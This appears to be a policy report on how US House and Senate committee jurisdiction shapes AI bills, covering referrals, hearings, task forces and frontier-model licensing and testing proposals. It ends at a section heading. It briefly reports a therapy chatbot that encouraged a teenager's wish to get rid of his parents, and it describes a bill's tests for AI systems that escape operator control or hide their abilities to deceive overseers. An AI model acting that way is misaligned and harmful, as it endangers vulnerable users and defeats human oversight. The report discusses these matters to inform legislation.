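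Several agencies also answer to more than one committee. The same Energy and Commerce resolution lists CISA, although House rules give the Department of Homeland Security's cybersecurity functions to the Homeland Security Committee. The Future of Life Institute lists the FTC under both House Judiciary and Energy and Commerce. A sponsor who assigns a job to one of these agencies may therefore still have to deal with two committee chairs.

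The House Oversight Committee can discuss far more AI issues than it can legislate on. In April 2026, one of its subcommittees held a roundtable on AI (AP, *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI*, 2026). One member worried that federal workers were putting sensitive data into chatbots, which is clearly within the committee's jurisdiction. Another asked whether it should be illegal for AI systems to make pornographic images using a real person's likeness, but a bill to create that crime would go to Judiciary. A third was concerned that a model might refuse to support lethal military action, which falls to Armed Services.

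The Science Committee's research subcommittee was in a similar position in January 2026, when it questioned Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, about using federal law to displace, or preempt, state AI laws. President Trump had asked Kratsios to help draft a proposal to do this, according to Roll Call's *White House holds back on national AI framework specifics* (2026). The House Science Committee lists his office among the subcommittee's responsibilities, so its members had good reason to question him. Their claim to a preemption bill would be much weaker, because the committee's list does not cover limits on state regulation.

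The Senate's written rule is an incomplete guide to its committees' jurisdiction, so senators and staff also have to know the relevant resolutions and past practice. The rule still calls the homeland security committee Governmental Affairs and does not list homeland security among its subjects, because a 2004 resolution changed the committee's name and jurisdiction without amending the rule. The list for Senate Judiciary includes criminal proceedings and prisons but has no general entry for criminal law.

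### How BIS and CAISI answer to different committees

BIS and CAISI are both in the Commerce Department, but different committees write the laws that govern them:

- House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking have jurisdiction over BIS, because it administers export controls.
- House Science and Senate Commerce have jurisdiction over CAISI, because it belongs to NIST.

House Energy and Commerce has a broader claim to jurisdiction over the Department of Commerce as a whole. All of these committees can question the Secretary of Commerce, who is responsible for both offices. The division of jurisdiction matters more when a committee wants to change what both offices do.

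Suppose a chip bill required BIS to base its licensing decisions partly on how capable a model the chips could train, and required CAISI to supply the estimates. In the House, the bill would go to the Foreign Affairs Committee, but the Science Committee could claim the section on CAISI. In the Senate, the whole bill would go to the Banking Committee, which could write a new duty for an office it does not normally oversee. The Senate Commerce Committee would then have to oversee how CAISI carried out that duty.

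In each chamber, one appropriations subcommittee handles the Commerce Department's budget, which includes annual funding for both BIS and NIST. Its members can compare the two offices' staffing and costs, but a spending bill lasts a year and is poorly suited to designing a permanent licensing system.

### An illustration: a bill to license large training runs

The following licensing bill is hypothetical, and its referrals are inferences from the rules and precedents. A parliamentarian could disagree with them.

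The bill would require a developer to get a licence from a new Commerce Department office before training a model with more than 10^26 operations. Energy Department laboratories would test the model. Training without a licence would be a crime. The bill would also bar employers from retaliating against employees who reported violations. States could not impose their own rules on the same training.

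In the House, each of these provisions could bring in a committee:

| Provision | Clause of House Rule X | Likely committee |
|---|---|---|
| Licence from the Commerce Department | 1(f)(5), interstate and foreign commerce | Energy and Commerce, as primary committee |
| Tests at Energy Department laboratories | 1(p)(1), nonmilitary energy laboratories | Science |
| Criminal penalties | 1(l)(7), criminalization | Judiciary |
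| Whistleblower protection | 1(e)(6), labor generally | Education and Workforce |
| Preemption of state law | 1(f)(5), commerce, or 1(n)(11), federal relations with the states | Energy and Commerce, possibly also Oversight |

The bill would probably go to at least four committees. Energy and Commerce would be the primary committee because the licence is the bill's main subject and the other provisions support it.

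Some of these referrals depend on which laboratories the bill names. The Science Committee's clause covers only nonmilitary laboratories. Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, which design nuclear weapons, would be natural places to test whether a model could help someone build one. If the bill named them, Armed Services could claim a share of the bill through its jurisdiction over military uses of nuclear energy.

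Jurisdiction over the whistleblower provision depends on whom it protects. A 2007 precedent gives Education and Workforce sole jurisdiction over a bill that amended the family leave law only for private-sector employees. By analogy, protection for an AI company's staff would fall to that committee alone. If the bill also protected federal employees at the licensing office, Oversight could claim jurisdiction too, because it oversees the civil service.

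The preemption provision is the hardest to assign to a committee. Oversight has jurisdiction over relations between the federal government and the states, but Energy and Commerce could argue that the provision completes its regulation of the industry. Judiciary has a precedent from 1959, when the House recognised its jurisdiction over bills limiting states' power to tax interstate commerce. Judiciary would already have the bill because of the criminal penalties, so the committees would dispute which of them could amend the preemption language.

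The Senate would probably send the whole bill to Commerce, because the bill would mainly regulate an industry. Judiciary, HELP, and Energy and Natural Resources each have jurisdiction over part of the text, but none would receive the bill unless senators agreed to a special arrangement. Commerce would therefore write the criminal penalties and the labour protections as well as the licence.

### How changing the bill changes the answer

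Moving the licensing power to another agency could change the referrals in one chamber but not the other. If CAISI issued the licences, the House Science Committee would gain a claim to the bill's central provision through its jurisdiction over NIST, which houses CAISI. Energy and Commerce would probably remain primary, since the bill would still mainly regulate companies, but the case would be closer. The Senate referral would stay the same because the Senate Commerce Committee also oversees NIST.

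Giving the licensing job to BIS would make jurisdiction harder to settle, especially if the sponsor wrote the licence into the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which authorises the chip export controls. House Foreign Affairs could then claim part of the bill, even though training a model in Texas is not an export. In the Senate, the Banking Committee could argue that the bill belonged with other changes to that law, and the Commerce Committee would reply that the predominant subject was licensing domestic training. The Senate's predominant-subject rule does not clearly favour either committee.

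If the Energy Department issued the licences, Senate Energy and Natural Resources would have a reasonable claim based on its jurisdiction over the department's laboratories, though Commerce could still base a claim on the duties placed on AI companies. The House would not need to involve another committee, because Energy and Commerce has jurisdiction over the department's general management and Science has jurisdiction over the laboratories. A new independent agency would bring in House Oversight, which handles reorganisations of the executive branch. Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs has similar wording in its jurisdiction, but to receive the bill it would need to show that creating the agency, rather than licensing AI, was the bill's main subject.

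Dropping provisions would matter much more in the House than in the Senate:

- Replacing the criminal penalties with fines imposed by the Commerce Department would remove Judiciary's clearest claim.
- Removing the whistleblower protection would take out Education and Workforce.
- Letting the Commerce office choose private testers would take out the Science Committee, provided that the office was not part of NIST.

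With all three changes, the bill might go to Energy and Commerce alone, if Oversight did not press its claim on preemption. In the Senate it would still go to Commerce. Removing the licence but keeping the laboratory tests would have a larger effect in the Senate, because Energy and Natural Resources could argue that its subject predominated. In the House, that change would probably make Science the primary committee.

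A sponsor would also have to be careful about how the bill raises money. A fee that covered the cost of reviewing applications would probably not change the referrals. A tax on large training runs would raise revenue, so the House would also refer the bill to Ways and Means, and the Senate would send the entire bill to Finance.

These changes would also weaken the law. Employees may be the only people outside management who know that a company has trained a model without a licence, so removing their protection would make the law harder to enforce. Fines may not deter a company that expects to earn far more from the model.

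### Drafting a bill for a preferred committee

Members word their bills with committee referral in mind, a practice Walter Oleszek calls "artful phraseology". Before introducing a bill, sponsors and their staff often meet privately with the House Parliamentarian to ask which committee would get it, whether others would share it, and which would be primary. They want to avoid an unsympathetic chair, or two committees with opposite views of the bill.

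A sponsor can steer a bill toward a preferred committee by choosing which existing law to amend. In Oleszek's example, a sponsor who wants a telecommunications bill to go to Judiciary can write it as an amendment to the Sherman Antitrust Act, while one who prefers Energy and Commerce can amend the Telecommunications Act of 1996. Similarly, a bill against deceptive chatbots could amend the FTC's governing law and go to Energy and Commerce, or create a new fraud offence and go to Judiciary.

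Definitions can have the same effect. In 2005 the House Agriculture Committee received a bill on eminent domain, the government's power to take private property for public use. Judiciary usually handles that subject, but the bill's definition of "federal economic development program" connected it with rural development.

House rules leave room for competing claims over bills that create a right to sue. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, still a discussion draft, would let people sue AI developers when their systems cause harm through conduct that would be unlawful for a person. House Judiciary could cite its jurisdiction over civil proceedings. Energy and Commerce could cite a 1962 precedent that gives it bills creating civil remedies for false advertising and other violations of commercial ethics. Energy and Commerce's claim would be stronger the more closely the final text resembled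 consumer protection law.

Sponsors can also split a proposal into several bills, each within one committee's jurisdiction. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the sponsors of the Great American AI Act did this with a draft that could have gone to as many as eight House committees.

A sponsor can influence a bill's referral through drafting, but other committees can resist. A committee that thinks a bill belongs elsewhere can authorise a motion to change the referral, which the House decides without debate. Members rarely use this procedure because the committees usually settle the matter between themselves and then ask for unanimous consent. A sponsor also cannot easily avoid a committee by leaving out a provision and restoring it later. If Energy and Commerce added criminal penalties to the licensing bill at its markup, Judiciary could ask the Speaker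 for a sequential referral before the bill reached the floor.

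## How does the division affect which AI questions Congress takes up?

Committees tend to take up the AI questions that fit the subjects they already handle, so dividing AI among many committees brings a wider range of questions before Congress. Jurisdiction has less influence on how members answer those questions. Senators on both Judiciary and Commerce have described AI as a contest with China, and a committee can reverse its approach when its chair changes. Most of the evidence comes from hearings, which committees can hold on almost any subject and which need not lead to a bill.

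### How a committee shapes an issue

In the early 1990s the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones argued that how officials define an issue depends partly on the venue where they handle it, such as a congressional committee, a court or a government agency. A committee has familiar witnesses and members who often chose it for its subjects, so it may hear much more from one side of an issue than the other. King (1994), in *The Nature of Congressional Committee Jurisdictions*, mentions their work on tobacco, which committees could treat as a farming issue or a health issue. When another committee takes up an issue under a different description, the original committee can lose its monopoly on it.

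Baumgartner and Jones followed issues over decades and found that dramatic policy changes generally came with a rise in government attention, or with attention from a venue that had not been involved before. It is harder to show that the new venue caused the change. Health committees may have taken up tobacco because voters already saw smoking as dangerous, in which case this new view of smoking partly caused the change of committee.

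Biotechnology is a closer comparison with AI, because it was also a new technology with uses in many fields. Sheingate (2006), in *Structure and Opportunity*, studied 30 years of congressional attention to biotechnology and found that committees with broader jurisdictions were more active. The effect varied widely even within biotechnology, and Sheingate concludes that attention depends on how well an issue fits the existing committees. On this account, the two commerce committees should be especially active on AI, but their breadth alone is not enough to predict which AI questions they will take up. The study measures attention through hearings, and a committee can hold many hearings on a subject without producing a law.

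### How a committee gains a new subject

A committee can hold a hearing on a subject without gaining the right to receive bills on it. King distinguishes the jurisdiction written in the rules from what he calls "common law" jurisdiction, which develops through precedents set when bills are referred to committees. To study how common law jurisdiction develops, he examined 2,534 hearings that the House Commerce Committee, now Energy and Commerce, held between 1947 and 1990. He left out hearings with no bill attached when he measured the growth of the committee's jurisdiction, because only referrals set binding precedents.

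Just after the 1946 reorganisation, more than 90 percent of the committee's hearing activity, measured in printed pages, was on subjects the rules gave it. By 1974, more than a third was on other subjects. King counted 133 issues on which the committee gained new jurisdiction over the whole period, or about three a year. In 110 of these, the issue came up with a bill on a subject the committee already controlled.

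A small early claim to jurisdiction could become valuable much later. The committee gained car safety in 1956 through its jurisdiction over transport, so it was well placed when Ralph Nader's campaign made the subject prominent in the 1960s. Its hold on health policy went back to bills on shipping and quarantine at seaports in the 1790s. King concludes that committees with wide jurisdiction gain more of it, while the others keep getting the same bills.

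King also found that the committee expanded at almost the same rate under John Dingell, who was famous for seizing new subjects, as under Oren Harris, whom some observers thought unaggressive. This suggests that a broad starting jurisdiction matters more than an ambitious chair. However, King chose this committee because people in Congress considered it the most expansive in the House, so other committees probably gained less jurisdiction.

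*Nonlegislative Hearings and Policy Change in Congress* (Talbert, Jones and Baumgartner, 1995) argues that committee chairs use hearings without a bill, which are loosely regulated, to claim new issues and to push reluctant rival committees into acting. The study draws on interviews with committee staff and an analysis of all hearings on drug abuse, nuclear power, pesticides and smoking from 1945 to 1986. It found hearings without a bill particularly important for redefining issues and encroaching on another committee's jurisdiction. All four subjects became controversial, so the study is weaker evidence about hearings that nobody followed up.

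Hearings are much less likely to concern a bill than they were in the 1980s, according to a researcher interviewed in the Niskanen Center's *Do congressional committees still make policy*. A series of AI hearings is therefore a weak sign that a committee is about to legislate. It may show what the chair finds interesting or hopes to control later.

### What different committees asked in 2023

The spring of 2023 is a useful time to compare committees, because ChatGPT had drawn the attention of all of them at once. POLITICO's *‘It’s got everyone’s attention’* describes what their members were working on within a few weeks of each other:

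- Leaders of House Energy and Commerce were debating whether to put AI rules into a consumer privacy bill.
- A Senate Armed Services subcommittee gave the RAND Corporation think tank and two defence contractors two months to recommend legislation on the Pentagon's use of AI.
- Nancy Mace, who chaired a House Oversight subcommittee, was preparing a bill to make federal agencies disclose how they used AI.

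Each group chose a problem its committee already had some power over. They were reacting to the same technology at the same time, so this is better evidence for the influence of jurisdiction than a comparison between different years. But there are only a few cases, and members may have joined these committees because they already cared about privacy or defence.

Counts of AI hearings give only a rough picture. The Brennan Center's *Congress Is Woefully Unprepared to Regulate Tech* (2023), an article from a law and policy institute that wants a committee devoted to technology, reports at least ten AI hearings in eight committees or subcommittees between March and early July 2023. The article doesn't explain what counted as an AI hearing, and because it groups committees with subcommittees, its total doesn't show how the work was divided between full committees.

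Better counts are possible but would take time. Hiray, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *CoCoHD*, assembled records of 32,697 hearings held from January 1997 to January 2024. They had to correct inconsistent committee names in the official data and identify the subcommittees involved. They also warn that official transcripts can take months or years to appear. A count of AI mentions in transcripts would therefore miss many of the latest hearings, especially from committees that publish slowly. Counting bills also has problems. The R Street Institute's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025) counts more than 1,000 AI-related bills in the first four months of that year, but most of them were in state legislatures.

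### The Judiciary and Commerce hearings

The Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law held six hearings called "Oversight of AI" in 2023 and 2024, when Democrats had the majority. The first three were about how to regulate AI in general. The fourth was about journalism, which relates to the committee's work on copyright and monopolies. The fifth was about election deepfakes, although the Senate Rules Committee is mainly responsible for federal elections. At the sixth, the subcommittee heard from people who had worked inside AI companies or studied them.

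Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied all six, with 21 witnesses and about 15 hours of testimony. She grouped passages by theme and identified three beliefs that industry witnesses often expressed and senators took up:

- AI will bring enormous benefits, such as cures for cancer.
- Nobody can stop its development.
- American companies are building AI that promotes the country's interests and values.

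Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chair, said at one hearing that he didn't expect a pause in AI development. Senator Chris Coons worried that Chinese AI would reinforce the values of the Chinese Communist Party, and wanted AI that strengthened democracy and open markets. Leach argues that such beliefs make strict limits on AI companies seem unworkable or un-American, and help senators overlook harms already occurring.

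This is probably too strong. Blumenthal and the subcommittee's senior Republican, Josh Hawley, also proposed licensing advanced models, so these beliefs did not rule out strict regulation. Leach describes the participants as overwhelmingly from the technology industry, but her own list puts only eight of the 21 witnesses in that category alone. Another five combined an industry role with other work or had left the industry. Leach coded the testimony alone. She did not compare it with another committee's, so her study can show that senators on Judiciary talked about rivalry with China, but not whether they did so less than senators elsewhere.

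Senate Commerce held a hearing called "Winning the AI Race" on May 8, 2025. Ted Cruz, the committee's Republican chair, said the country needed to "remove restraints on the AI supply chain". The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, contrasts this with the first Judiciary hearing, on May 16, 2023. Senators and witnesses at that earlier hearing discussed licences, audits and a new federal regulator, and some were open to following European rules. Cruz and others criticised European rules at the 2025 hearing, along with the growing number of state laws.

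Cruz followed the hearing in September with the SANDBOX Act. The bill would let AI companies request renewable two-year waivers from federal regulations that hinder their work, but they would have to explain how they would manage the risks. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy would coordinate the requests with the agencies that enforce the rules. The bill treats existing regulation as the main problem, while the Judiciary subcommittee had mostly discussed a lack of regulation.

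The contrast may reflect more than the difference between the two committees, because a good deal else had changed in those two years. Republicans had won the Senate, and President Trump had replaced his predecessor's AI policy with one that put American dominance first. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified at both hearings. In 2023 he urged senators to regulate AI, and in 2025 he said that requiring government approval in advance would be "disastrous". The R Street Institute thinks the new White House policy probably encouraged technology leaders to change their position.

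Senate Commerce is further evidence that the chair matters. If Maria Cantwell replaces Cruz as chair in January, her plan for enforceable standards could shift the committee's focus from waivers to new duties, with no change in its jurisdiction.

### Rivalry with China

Seven weeks after Cruz's hearing, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, which focuses on competition with China, held its own. The committee's chair, John Moolenaar, said the US was in "a new Cold War" with AI at its centre, according to the transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025). He presented his Chip Security Act as part of the response and called for "airtight export controls".

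Cruz and Moolenaar were Republicans in the same Congress, under the same president, and both wanted the US to stay ahead of China. But Cruz emphasised removing restraints on American companies, while Moolenaar wanted tighter restrictions on what those companies could sell. Comparing the two men avoids most of the problems with comparing 2023 and 2025. Their difference also fits venue theory, since Cruz's committee oversees much of the domestic technology industry and the House created Moolenaar's committee to examine competition with China. However, a member could support both aims.

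House Foreign Affairs also treats AI as a question of foreign access to American technology. Its one bill on dangerous capabilities in AI models, the ENFORCE Act, dealt with those capabilities only through export controls.

The select committee discussed much more than export controls. Raja Krishnamoorthi, then its senior Democrat, described a therapy chatbot that had encouraged a teenager's wish to get rid of his parents. He also said he was working on a bill to require artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, to be aligned with human values. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told members that the US was in two races, a familiar one with China for economic and military advantage and humanity's race against time to prepare for superintelligent systems that people might be unable to control.

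Beall wanted Congress to set up a classified programme to test the risk of losing control of AI models. If uncontrollable systems seemed close, he thought the US should consider limited talks with China about reducing the danger. Thomas Mahnken, who leads a defence think tank, warned that the US could fall behind either by slowing down out of fear or by carelessly letting China take its technology.

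Members can therefore hear about both foreign rivalry and domestic safety at one hearing, but would have to send the resulting bills to different committees. A bill on Beall's testing programme might go to Science or Armed Services, depending on which agency ran it. At the hearing, Krishnamoorthi announced a bill with Moolenaar to stop the federal government using Chinese and Russian AI models. The bill was meant to counter China, but because it covers what agencies may use, it is close to the House Oversight Committee's work on federal procurement.

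### Attempts to coordinate from above

Party leaders have tried to work around the division by creating groups that span committees. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, announced a broad plan for AI in April 2023. POLITICO reported that key committee leaders had not known about it beforehand. Cantwell, who then chaired Senate Commerce, was cautious, saying there were "lots of things that people just want to clarify". Brian Schatz, another Democrat on the committee, was more willing to cross the usual boundaries because AI would affect everyone.

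Schumer had some reason to think this could work, because a vague plan for technology investment he proposed in 2019 eventually became the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, a large law on chip manufacturing and research. For AI, he formed a working group with Democrat Martin Heinrich and Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young. The group held three briefings for senators and then, in the autumn of 2023, nine private forums with more than 150 experts. The forums covered subjects that normally belong to separate committees, including jobs, elections, copyright and national security.

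The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group published its conclusions in *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* in May 2024. Its four senators wrote that AI "does not neatly fall into the jurisdiction of any single committee" and asked committees to work together and agree on definitions of key terms. But they intended only to complement the committees' work, and repeatedly asked "the relevant committees" to write the legislation.

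The group's most specific request was for the Appropriations Committee to raise federal spending on non-defence AI to at least $32 billion a year. The priorities for this money included new computer systems and staff for BIS, which administers chip controls, and funding for the office that later became CAISI, which tests models. Because Appropriations handles both budgets, the group could cover both areas in one request without asking any committee to give up jurisdiction.

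The House set up a bipartisan AI task force in 2024, with 12 members from each party. Its report that December ran to more than 250 pages, with 66 findings and 89 recommendations, according to the Computing Research Association's summary, *Bipartisan House Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Releases Wide-Ranging Policy Report*. The task force supported research funding but set no target for it. It also favoured gradual change and regulation by sector, which would leave health AI with health regulators and financial AI with financial regulators. This approach uses those regulators' expertise. It also fits the existing committees, because each could keep the sector it already had.

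Neither group could report a bill, because neither chamber had given it legislative jurisdiction. The members could introduce bills, but the usual referral rules would have sent those bills to standing committees. Even if Schumer had bypassed referral, he would probably have needed the relevant chairs' support. The leaders could have asked their chambers for a committee with power over AI bills, but that would have taken power from existing committees. An advisory group was easier to create because the chairs had little to lose.

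The House effort did not remain bipartisan. In December 2025 Hakeem Jeffries announced a Democratic commission on AI and said Republicans had "abandoned" the task force. *Leader Jeffries Announces New House Democratic Commission on AI* (Office of Rep. Zoe Lofgren, 2025) lists Ted Lieu, Josh Gottheimer and Valerie Foushee as the commission's leaders. Lofgren and Frank Pallone joined them as the senior Democrats on the Science Committee and the Energy and Commerce Committee, respectively. The commission was to meet throughout 2026 with companies, other interested groups and the committees of jurisdiction.

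A party commission cannot report bills either, but this one has closer links to committees that can. Senior minority members often become chairs when their party wins control, so the commission's ideas may reach markup more easily from January. The senior Democrats on Judiciary and Foreign Affairs were not among its leaders, so it is better placed to coordinate model testing with rules for companies than to coordinate either with criminal law or chip exports.

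### Whether many venues help

Lewallen (2012), in *Incentives and Competition for Information in Congress*, reviews arguments that having several committees work on the same subject produces more information and protects Congress if one committee does its job badly. The opposing argument is that each committee may leave the work to the others.

Lewallen tested this using the select committee on energy independence and global warming, which the House created in 2007 without power to report bills. He found that several standing committees gave more attention to the same issues, although they could have ignored the select committee or relied on its research if they cared only about writing laws.

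The size of the effect is uncertain. Energy and Commerce devoted 26 percent of its hearings to energy and the environment in 2007, up from an average of 18 percent over the previous six years. But it held fewer hearings overall, so the number on those subjects fell slightly, from an average of 13 to 11. The number at Science rose more clearly, from about nine a year to 19. Democrats had also just won the House, and Speaker Nancy Pelosi had promised climate legislation that year, which could explain some of the change.

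Lewallen (2018), in *Congressional Attention and Opportunity Structures*, found that over two Congresses the select committee held more climate hearings than any other committee and called different witnesses. This is the best support for having many venues, though it's unclear how far it applies to AI. The Brennan Center points out that committee staff often invite experts they already know, many of them in Washington, and that the House Science Committee's staff shrank by nearly 45 percent between 1994 and 2016. If several committees with too few technical staff call the same company executives, the extra hearings may add little expertise.

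Competition over jurisdiction may also affect the content of bills. *Committee Jurisdiction, Congressional Behavior and Policy Outcomes* (de Figueiredo, 2013) argues that it generally leads to more moderate policies, and examines the idea using internet copyright and other intellectual property bills from 1999 and 2000. A sponsor may propose something other than what they most want in order to win jurisdiction. A more moderate AI bill could be easier to accept, but it could also lack the provisions needed to make it effective.

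Bills shared among committees seem less likely to pass. King reports that in 1983 and 1984 the House passed 7.2 percent of measures sent to several committees at once and nearly 17 percent of those sent to one. Sharing may not have caused the difference, because bills on several subjects are often more controversial. A House parliamentarian also told King that many shared bills had no chance anyway, so there was no harm in letting more committees see them.

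Having many committees also gives members other places to raise a question if one chair ignores it, but rescuing a particular bill is harder. In the summer of 2022, House Energy and Commerce approved a privacy bill by a large bipartisan majority. The bill would have required evaluations of AI tools that companies used for "consequential" decisions, which software lobbyists thought might include hiring, housing and bank lending. POLITICO reports that Cantwell blocked it almost single-handedly by refusing to take it up in Senate Commerce. Other senators could still hold hearings on AI and privacy, and the Judiciary subcommittee began its series of hearings in May 2023, but those hearings did not move the bill out of her committee.

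## What happened to bills to license frontier models or regulate them by compute?

Since 2023 senators have proposed licensing frontier models, requiring developers to submit the largest ones for government testing, and banning the most dangerous ones. By early December 2026 no Senate committee was known to have voted on any of these proposals. The Senate sent both bills with a 10^26 compute threshold to the Commerce Committee alone, so the need to get through several committees did not stop them. Commerce received one two weeks before the Congress ended and has had the other since September 2025, under a chair who has mostly wanted fewer federal rules on AI.

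### The Blumenthal-Hawley framework of 2023

In September 2023, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who led the Senate Judiciary subcommittee's hearings on AI that year, published a short framework for a law. It called for a new independent body to license companies that developed sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition, but it set no compute threshold. Companies would have had to manage risks, test models before release and report harmful incidents, and the new body could have audited them.

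Beyond licensing, it would have let people harmed by AI sue the companies responsible, and it would have used export controls to keep advanced models and chips from China and other adversaries. In the House, a bill with all these parts would probably have gone to several committees, including Foreign Affairs for the export controls.

Blumenthal and Hawley did not introduce the framework as a bill, so no committee could mark it up. Their Judiciary subcommittee held a hearing on it within days, but a bill might have gone to a different committee. Judiciary's strongest claim to jurisdiction was over the provisions on lawsuits, while the licence would have regulated an industry, which is the Commerce Committee's responsibility. The two senators would probably have needed another committee's chair to schedule a vote.

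### What Senate Commerce approved in July 2024

The Commerce Committee, then chaired by Maria Cantwell, approved a group of AI bills on July 31, 2024. They relied on standards, research and disclosure:

- The Future of AI Innovation Act, from Cantwell and Republican Todd Young, would have given a firm legal basis to the NIST office that later became CAISI. The first title of the Senate Commerce Committee's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024) has the word "voluntary" in its heading.
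- The AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act, from Republican John Thune and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, would have set disclosure and testing duties for certain uses of AI.
- The CREATE AI Act would have established a National AI Research Resource to give researchers access to computing power and data.
- A bill on technical standards would have had NIST and the State Department help Americans take part in writing them, according to AIP's *Promoting United States Leadership in Standards Act of 2024*.

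The Thune-Klobuchar bill came closest to regulating companies. As introduced in November 2023, it based its main duties on what a system was used for. A company using AI in decisions about housing, jobs or credit would have had to report to the Commerce Department on the system's design and safety. For more sensitive uses, such as running critical infrastructure, companies would have had to test their systems against federal standards and certify their own compliance. The testing duties would not have applied to a frontier model with none of these uses, however much computation went into it.

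Even a voluntary testing office prompted heated debate in that Congress over what regulatory powers, if any, it should have, according to the R Street Institute.

The committee approved the bills, but none received a floor vote. The U.S. Senate's official record, *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2024* (2024), shows that Cantwell reported the Thune-Klobuchar bill on December 18, more than four months after the markup. She reported the CREATE AI Act a day earlier, according to Congress Docket's *CREATE AI Act of 2024*. The Future of AI Innovation Act also reached the Senate calendar that week, as number 725, but went no further, according to The Lobby News' *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024*. The bills lapsed when the Congress ended on January 3, 2025.

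### Romney's bill to review models before release

Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, introduced the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act on December 19, 2024, with Jack Reed, Jerry Moran, Angus King and Maggie Hassan. The bill covered only chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber threats, a limit the sponsors stressed in an announcement from Hassan's office, *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*.

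The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) covered a model only if it met three conditions:

- Its training used more than 10^26 operations.
- It was a broadly capable, general-purpose model, or its purpose was to produce outputs on biology, chemistry, radioactive materials, nuclear development or cyber capabilities.
- People in the US could use it.

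A new AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department would have run the scheme, under an official confirmed by the Senate. The process would have worked like this:

1. During development, the company would follow the office's standards for red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. It would also follow federal cybersecurity standards for protecting the model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training.
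2. Before release, the company would run an evaluation designed by the office. This would compare the threats someone could create using the model with those they could create without it.
3. The company would notify the office and send it the results.
4. The office could then open a review, which it would have to finish within 90 days.
5. If the office found that the company had not done enough to reduce the risks, it could prohibit release. The company could ask for another review or appeal to the Secretary of Commerce.

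The scheme was slightly weaker than a licence, because a company that had done the evaluation and given notice could release its model unless the office prohibited it. The text did not expressly require the company to wait for a review to finish, though it let the Secretary set timelines by regulation. Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model could have gone to prison for up to ten years. Other violations would have carried fines of up to $1 million a day.

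The bill would also have required anyone who owned a data centre capable of 10^20 operations a second to report its location. Running at full speed, such a centre could reach the 10^26 threshold in under twelve days. Companies that sold advanced chips or cloud computing to foreign customers would have had to check who the customers were, who owned them and where they would use the product. The bill identified the chips by their export control classifications.

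The Senate nevertheless sent the whole bill to Commerce, not Banking. In the House, the bill could also have gone to Foreign Affairs because of its customer checks and to Judiciary because of its prison terms.

The sponsors had worked on the problem in a different committee, Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs. One of its subcommittees, with Hassan as chair and Romney as the senior Republican, held a hearing in September 2023 on threats from advanced technology. The bill's findings cite that hearing, where witnesses testified that the government might lack the authority to respond to the risks. Of the bill's five sponsors, only Moran sat on Commerce.

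Congress Docket's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* lists two actions on the bill, its introduction and its referral, both on December 19. Romney was about to retire, and the Congress had fifteen days left. The bill's failure therefore gives almost no evidence about whether Commerce would have supported it.

### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill to make testing compulsory

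Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the AI Risk Evaluation Act on September 29, 2025. The bill would start with government tests rather than the immediate licensing they proposed in their 2023 framework. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) covers any AI system trained with more than 10^26 operations, whatever its purpose, if the developer intends it for use in interstate or foreign commerce.

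The Energy Department would have 90 days to set up a testing programme. Developers would have to take part and, if asked, hand over a system's code, training data, weights and details of its training. They could not release a system without complying. Violators would be fined at least $1 million a day, which was the maximum in Romney's bill, but would not face prison.

The tests would cover a wider range of dangers than Romney's bill did. They would look for signs that a system might escape its operators' control, deceive them by hiding its abilities, or threaten critical infrastructure. The dangers listed also include significant damage to civil liberties, economic competition and labour markets. Some of the tests would be classified, and independent testers would take part where feasible.

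The bill would require developers to take part in testing but sets no standard that their models must meet. A developer that refused the tests would break the law, but the department would have no power under the bill to stop the release of a model it found dangerous.

Within 360 days, the department would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, with recommendations on certification and licensing. It would also have to propose options, including nationalisation, for preventing or managing superintelligence if that seemed likely to arise. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

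Chemical Facility Security News, a blog on industrial security rules, objects in its *Review* (2025) that the duty to hand over information, backed by a penalty, is already "a de facto regulatory scheme", and predicts that it would certainly grow into active regulation. The description is fair, since few companies would regard surrendering their model weights on request as voluntary. The prediction is weaker, because the department could not refuse permission to a developer that had complied without another law.

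The bill's referral shows how strong the Commerce Committee's claim to AI has become in the Senate. The bill would make the Energy Department the regulator, but the Senate sent it to Commerce rather than to Energy and Natural Resources, perhaps because it would impose duties on companies developing AI for interstate commerce.

Neither Hawley nor Blumenthal sits on the Commerce Committee. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican on the committee, became a cosponsor in March 2026. Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026) suggested that her position as a subcommittee chair might now be enough to get the bill considered, though industry opposition could still stop it. LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* lists her as the only cosponsor among the committee's 28 members and shows no action after the referral.

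The Commerce Committee received this bill in the same month that its chair, Ted Cruz, introduced the SANDBOX Act, his own bill on waivers for AI companies. That is only indirect evidence of his view, but a chair trying to relax existing rules had little reason to spend committee time on new ones.

### The Sanders-Casar ban on superintelligence

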